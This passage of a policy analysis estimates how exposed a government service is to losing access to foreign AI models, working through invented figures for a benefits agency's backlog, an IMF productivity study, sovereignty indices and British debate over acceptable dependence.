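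A drill may not reveal that the fallback depends on the same cloud company as the main model. Suppose the agency rents Provider B's model from the cloud company that already supplies Provider A's. If the technician blocks only Provider A, the agency switches to Provider B in an hour and the drill appears to succeed. But the agency would lose both models if the cloud company closed the agency's account, so the technician has to block the whole account in at least one drill.

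## Combining the measures into an estimate of exposure

The benefits agency's exposure is the loss it should expect from cutoffs in an average year. To calculate it, the agency needs its replacement time, its drill results and the yearly chance of a cutoff. It has estimated the first two but has to guess the third. All of the agency's figures are invented for this example.

### The loss in one cutoff

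On each day without its main model, the agency falls behind by the number of letters that arrive minus the number it can still answer. The loss in one cutoff is the sum of these daily shortfalls:

L = (d₁ − c₁) + (d₂ − c₂) + … + (d_T − c_T)

Here d is one day's demand, c is that day's capacity, and T is the number of working days until access returns or a replacement works, whichever comes first. The sum, measured in letters, is the area under the cost curve that Keohane and Nye drew for countries after an oil shock.

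Each working day 20,000 letters arrive. In the drills, clerks working by hand left 15,000 of them unanswered, and clerks using the fallback left 4,000.

Suppose Provider A's model never comes back, and the agency has had Provider B's model approved but has never rehearsed. It needs five working days to start the fallback. Only then does it begin moving to Provider B, which takes 77 calendar days, or 55 working days. The replacement is ready at the end of day 60, when the backlog is

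5 × 15,000 + 55 × 4,000 = 295,000 letters

An agency that has rehearsed its fallback starts it on the first morning. If it has also tuned Provider B's model and ported its connections in advance, it only has to update the model for recent rule changes, test the whole workflow and train the clerks. This takes four weeks, so the backlog is 20 working days × 4,000 letters a day = 80,000 letters.

The table adds a cutoff of 18 working days, half as long again as the June withdrawal would have been for the agency:

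| Length of cutoff (all figures invented) | Unprepared | Rehearsed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 working days | 127,000 letters | 72,000 letters | 55,000 |
| More than 60 working days | 295,000 letters | 80,000 letters | 215,000 |

In the short cutoff, the whole difference of 55,000 letters comes from starting the fallback five days sooner. The long cutoff adds 160,000 letters to that difference because Provider B's model is ready 40 days earlier. An agency that expects short cutoffs should therefore spend on drills first, and one that fears a permanent cutoff should prepare a second provider.

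The formula only covers the period until the replacement works, and the backlog remains after that. With a working model, the 300 clerks can answer 20,000 letters a day, just enough to keep up with new post. If overtime let them answer 2,000 more a day, they would need 148 working days to clear a backlog of 295,000 letters, or 40 to clear 80,000. Some of the unprepared agency's claimants would still be waiting for a reply nearly seven months after the replacement began working.

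The loss also depends on who ordered the cutoff. If a US order stopped Provider B too, the backlog would grow by 4,000 letters each working day for as long as the order lasted, even at the agency that had rehearsed. After a year of 250 working days, it would reach a million letters.

### Multiplying by the yearly chance

The expected loss is L multiplied by the yearly chance of such a cutoff:

| Yearly chance (all figures invented) | Long cutoff, unprepared | Long cutoff, rehearsed | 18 days, unprepared | 18 days, rehearsed |
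|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5,900 | 1,600 | 2,540 | 1,440 |
| 5% | 14,750 | 4,000 | 6,350 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 29,500 | 8,000 | 12,700 | 7,200 |

No actual year would look like these averages. A 5 per cent chance means about nineteen quiet years for every year with 295,000 unanswered letters. A minister who sees only the average of 14,750 letters might conclude that the agency could clear them with a few weeks of overtime.

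The rehearsed agency does better in every row, so preparation helps however likely a cutoff is. The likelihood matters when the agency decides how much to pay for preparation. Tuning Provider B's model and porting the connections in advance takes 205 staff-days, or €82,000, which is €20,500 a year over four years. Updating this standby system for two new releases a year takes another 80 staff-days, or €32,000, annually. The standby therefore costs €52,500 a year, and in a long cutoff it prevents a backlog of 160,000 letters.

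The clerks cost €120,000 a day and normally answer 20,000 letters, so each letter costs €6 in staff time. At that rate the standby saves €960,000 in a long cutoff, and it is worth buying if the yearly chance of such a cutoff is above about 5.5 per cent. If the government also counts €24 of harm to the claimant for each late letter, the saving rises to €4.8 million and the break-even chance falls to about 1.1 per cent. The agency can argue about the value of a late letter in public, with evidence from claimants, but it has much less evidence for the chance of a long cutoff.

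### Why past cases cannot supply the chance

To estimate the yearly chance of a cutoff from past cases, a planner needs to know how many cutoffs occurred and how many customers could have suffered one. The sanctions cases do not show how many customers were at risk. The June 2026 withdrawal was a single event and covered only models that were three days old.

A few years without a cutoff are weak evidence of how likely one is. Suppose a ministry has rented frontier models for four years without losing access to one. If the yearly chance of a cutoff were 2 per cent, the ministry would have had a 92 per cent chance of that record. At 10 per cent, it would still have had a 66 per cent chance, and at 50 per cent, a one in sixteen chance. The record is therefore almost useless for choosing between 2 and 10 per cent, although the ministry's decision about a standby depends on which is closer.

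The rules on foreign access are also changing too fast for an old rate to stay valid. Two weeks after restricting Anthropic's models, the US government delayed GPT-5.6. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites newspaper reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and then reversed the decision. The last two events affected official testers rather than public services, but they suggest a foreign government's access can narrow and widen again within months.

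Instead of choosing a single figure, a planner can find the chance at which the decision changes. If the standby is worth buying at both 2 and 3 per cent, the agency does not need to know which figure is right.

### Adding the services together

A government's total exposure is the sum over all its services:

E = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Each service has its own chance, p, and its own loss, L. Letters and ambulance call notes cannot be added, so the losses need a common unit. Staff time is the obvious choice. These are the losses if Provider A stopped for 18 working days and nobody had prepared:

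| Service (all figures invented) | Daily loss | Staff-hours lost in 18 days |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 60,000 users lose 10 minutes each | 180,000 |
| Benefits letters | Backlog of 127,000 by the last day | 14,300 |
| Ambulance call notes | 2,000 calls take 3 minutes longer | 1,800 |

Measured in staff-hours, the office assistant accounts for 92 per cent of the loss, the same distortion as in the spending figures. Any common unit involves a judgement about how to weigh one kind of harm against another, so the government should publish the staff-hours alongside the number of services in which harm would begin before the fallback started. For Provider A, that number is two, the letters and the ambulance notes.

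Adding expected losses is valid even if one order stops every service at once, but the losses grow when services fail together. In the agency's first drill, the fallback lost a day because another department was using the machines. After a real order, every department would need those machines and the same few engineers on the same morning. Drills that test one service at a time will therefore understate the total.

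### What the IMF calculated for Britain

The most detailed national estimate comes from International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) models firms that decide, task by task, whether AI is cheaper than a worker. In the model, AI raises British output by 3.26 per cent after five years and about 8 per cent after ten if access stays open and prices keep falling.

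They represent restricted access as a markup of 15, 25 or 40 per cent on the cost of adopting foreign AI, not as a cutoff, and they point to American deals that took 15 to 25 per cent of the revenue from some chip exports. They run each scenario again with a British alternative that delivers 90 per cent of the frontier models' benefits and is not subject to the markup. The table shows the effect after five years on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Without restrictions, AI raises it by 0.53 per cent.

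| Markup on foreign AI | Gain that remains | Extra gain from a British alternative | Gain lost even with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

With the 25 per cent markup, the gain in output shrinks from 3.26 to 0.54 per cent, a loss of about £82 billion a year. The British alternative recovers about £40 billion of this, and about £57 billion of the loss in the most severe case. In all three rows the first two figures add up to 0.30, so the alternative caps the loss however expensive foreign AI becomes. Similarly, a fallback lets the benefits agency answer 80 per cent of its letters however long the cutoff lasts.

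The result that a 25 per cent price rise could destroy most of the benefit of AI probably depends largely on the assumption that AI cuts the cost of a task by 27 per cent on average. A task that costs £100 by hand then costs £73 with AI. A 25 per cent markup raises this to about £91, which leaves little reason to switch, and a 40 per cent markup raises it to about £102, more than the worker costs. If AI halved the cost of a task, the same markups would do much less damage.

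Bellon and colleagues also cite an estimate that the cost of using AI models falls by about 90 per cent a year. At that rate, price cuts would offset a 25 per cent markup in five weeks. They assume that only part of the fall reaches customers, and adopting AI involves staff costs that are not falling. Even so, £82 billion looks high for a price rise of this size.

That figure should not be used as the cost of a cutoff. A firm facing a higher price can keep paying for its most valuable uses, but a firm that has lost access cannot. The model also covers the whole economy and counts growth that would not happen, whereas a benefits agency that is cut off loses a service it already runs. Bellon and colleagues finished the paper on 24 June, when Fable 5 was still switched off, yet they describe lost access as a speculative risk and say it does not currently constrain British firms.

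The paper concludes that a domestic alternative is worth much more as insurance than the £2 billion or so that the government has committed to AI. This comparison leaves out the chance of a disruption. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, recovering £40 billion is worth £0.8 billion a year, and if it is 10 per cent, £4 billion a year. Even at the lower figure, the spending would pay for itself within three years, but only if £2 billion bought an alternative that was 90 per cent as good, which the paper does not show.

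The 90 per cent figure looked optimistic in June, when the paper put the Chinese developer DeepSeek at about 74 per cent of the frontier on one index of ability. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached about 92 per cent of the best closed model's score on the index used to measure the lag of open-weight models. A firm or ministry can already download a model of roughly that quality, although an index score is a poor measure of economic benefit and Kimi is Chinese rather than British.

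### The assessment the Cabinet Office ordered

The British Cabinet Office has also told the business department to urgently assess what consumers and companies would lose without frontier models, according to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a Financial Times report. In August the department expected to finish within weeks, but the government does not seem to have published any result.

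The economic half of the assessment covers what British firms lose by going without a new model for even a few weeks while competitors abroad use it. This loss differs from the agency's backlog because a law firm that keeps its old model can do the same work as before, but may lose clients to a foreign rival that works faster. If every country lost the model at once, as in June, this loss would largely disappear.

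The security half covers whether foreign users of the newest models could find and exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone repaired them. The agency's formula leaves this out because it counts only the work that an office fails to do. A cyber agency could answer every request on time with an older model and still fall behind attackers who have the new one. The lag between its best available model and the attackers' best model is probably a better measure of its exposure than any backlog.

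### What the published scores measure

Several institutes publish scores or profiles of how far countries control their AI. A rehearsal and a standby cut the benefits agency's loss in a long cutoff by nearly three quarters, but the improvement would not change any of the published scores, because they measure other things.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counts government-backed projects that aim to make a country more self-reliant in AI. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries, with the most in India (11). Four fifths of the projects launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure, such as data centres, and some projects in the index are not yet operating. A government could launch several of these projects and still use an American model to process its benefit letters.

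The index is more useful as a guide to possible fallbacks. About 40 per cent of the model projects now train a model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one. CNAS judges all of these models to be far behind the frontier, but some do well at narrow tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, a model trained in Switzerland, and the fine-tuned version translates confidential documents better than a model from Meta's Llama family. A ministry that needs only good machine translation may already have a domestic substitute.

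*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) summarises profiles of 12 countries and blocs by the research group Augur, covering energy, computing, chips, data, models and critical minerals. Augur rates each country's autonomy, meaning control over its AI, and its resilience, meaning the ability to keep AI running through a shock. Resilience comes closest to dependence as defined here. Augur classes the United States and China as fully sovereign, and Israel, Singapore and Australia as largely dependent. But a national rating can mislead about a single department. The United States is rated fully sovereign, yet the Pentagon took 213 days to leave one provider.

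CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has a framework that doesn't produce a score. It classifies countries by why they want their own AI (national interest, control over technology or influence abroad) and which layers of the technology they build or rent. CSET applies it to the United States, China, France, India and Singapore. A government could use the framework to decide which kinds of dependence concern it, but would still have to measure them.

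According to CASSIS's *Measurement of Digital Dependence*, the University of Bonn's Digital Dependence Index compares 23 countries on 23 indicators, drawn mainly from trade in digital goods and services, communication networks and patents. Each country gets a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 marks it as more dependent. The indicators move slowly, so they would hardly have changed on the evening Fable 5 disappeared. The scale also runs from low sensitivity to high vulnerability, although Keohane and Nye treat sensitivity and vulnerability as separate kinds of harm.

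The European Commission's framework rates cloud providers instead of countries. InfoQ (2025) describes it as a scorecard with five levels, from SEAL-0 (no sovereignty) to SEAL-4 (full digital sovereignty). Besides a level, each provider receives an overall score built from 48 criteria, as the European Commission's *Sovereign cloud framework explained* (2026) sets out. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) groups the criteria under eight objectives with fixed weights:

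| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic sovereignty | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
| Technology | 15% |
| Law and jurisdiction | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

A procurement office can use the framework to choose a supplier that a foreign government would find harder to switch off. To know what happens if the supplier stops anyway, the office would need the agency's own measurements. Under the framework's weights, a provider with no protection from foreign law would still score 90 out of 100 if it had perfect marks elsewhere. The SEAL levels limit this problem by setting thresholds that a provider must meet, so a buyer should look at the level before the score.

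### How weights reverse a ranking

The same difficulty affects every index that adds unlike things together. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, write theirs out in full, which makes it easy to examine:

S = w_D × D + w_C × C + w_M × M + w_N × N

D stands for control over data, C for computing infrastructure, M for control over models, and N for how well AI reflects local languages and values. Each capacity runs from 0 to 1, and their weights add up to 1. Spending raises each capacity with diminishing returns, following 1 − e^(−ax), where x is the money spent and a is how well the country turns money into capacity. If a is 1 per billion, the first billion raises a capacity from 0 to 0.63 and the second adds only 0.23. Good data and computing make models easier to build, so M rises further when both are high.

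The index's weights are policy choices. Singh and Sengupta suggest that ministries, regional governments, academics and civil society groups should set them by structured scoring. They apply the index to India only qualitatively, finding the country stronger in data and computing than in models, and give no country a numerical score.

The estimate of exposure depends heavily on how the measures are combined. In a hypothetical example, Country X has built data centres and national datasets but rents its models, while Country Y has a good model of its own and little else.

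| | Data | Computing | Models | Norms | Score with equal weights | Score if models count for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Country Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Country X ranks ahead when the measures have equal weights, but Country Y ranks ahead when models count for half and the other measures share the rest equally. The order changes when the weight on models passes one third. Both weightings are defensible. Someone worried about a cutoff has good reason to put most of the weight on models, because domestic data and computing did not keep Fable 5 running in June. Norms would get more weight if the main worry were that a model cannot handle local languages. An institute would tell readers more by publishing the weight at which its ranking reverses as well as the ranking itself.

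The exposure estimate also contains weights, such as the €6 or €30 for each late letter. These are easier to dispute sensibly than the value of a point of data sovereignty, which nobody can state, because a claimant or an auditor can say what a late letter costs.

### How much dependence to accept

Once a government has an estimate, it has to decide whether the figure is too high. British politicians disagree about how to judge this, partly because they use "sovereignty" to mean different aims. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* distinguishes a harder meaning, in which a country builds every part of its AI at home, from a softer one, in which it keeps some control over the parts it rents.

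In July Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called for "a realistic plan to achieve sovereign capabilities in critical areas", as quoted in eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. Her committee wants ministers to say which technologies Britain should own, which it should develop with partners and which it can buy access to. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) notes that the previous government had sorted critical technologies in this way. Without this classification, officials have no standard for judging whether the benefits agency's 295,000 letters are acceptable.

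Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, says Britain should build leverage instead of trying to make everything itself. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he described three steps: securing enough of what Britain cannot make (including 100,000 advanced chips he said he had negotiated), spreading purchases over several suppliers, and building British products in selected areas such as life sciences, cybersecurity and chips for running models. He does not want to spend large sums of public money on a British frontier language model, and argues that defence would be less secure if it had to use something weaker than the best.

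Each of Narayan's steps acts on a different part of the exposure formula. Chips in Britain could run an open-weight model, which would raise the capacity left after a cutoff. More suppliers could shorten the replacement time, unless an order stops them all. Leverage is meant to lower the chance that anyone orders a cutoff, and this effect is the hardest to check. Britain asked for an exemption from the June order and did not get one. The refusal shows how little leverage Britain started with, but it doesn't settle whether Narayan's plan can work, because he hopes to build leverage over five years.

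Some proposals also aim to make a cutoff less likely. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that domestic capacity could deter a cutoff as well as soften one, presumably because there is less to gain from cutting off a country that can manage without the provider. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would be worth having, but it depends on the government most likely to order a cutoff keeping its promise. An agency should still test its own fallback with drills, because it can't test in advance whether a treaty will hold.

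Using less AI reduces dependence but also has drawbacks. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries that adopt AI slowly will lose influence, and that trying to build everything at home is a mistake. CSET argues more mildly that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. The size of the national benefit is uncertain. British ministers had used a figure of £400 billion, but Narayan has acknowledged that it came from a report commissioned by Google, and the government now expects £120 billion by 2030 (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). A minister who weighed the risk of a cutoff against the £400 billion figure would have accepted too much dependence.

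If the benefits agency had never adopted a model, it would need 1,200 clerks instead of 300 to answer 20,000 letters a day, at an extra cost of €90 million a year. Its exposure is an expected loss of €885,000 a year, even assuming that it never rehearses for a cutoff, that the chance of a long cutoff is 10 per cent a year and that each late letter costs €30. Giving up the model to avoid a cutoff would cost about a hundred times as much as the expected loss.

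That argument works for letters because the agency can answer a letter late and compensate the claimant. It fails for the ambulance service because a death in one year is hidden in an average over many years. For such services, a government can require the fallback to start before harm begins, a limit it can set without knowing the chance of a cutoff. British bank supervisors already apply a similar rule. The limit would be three days for the benefits letters and one hour for the ambulance call notes.

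Onwurah's committee could adopt the rule as a definition of acceptable dependence and ask auditors to check each service against it. The benefits agency that rehearsed its fallback would pass, since that fallback starts after two hours. The ambulance service would fail until it had tested a fallback.
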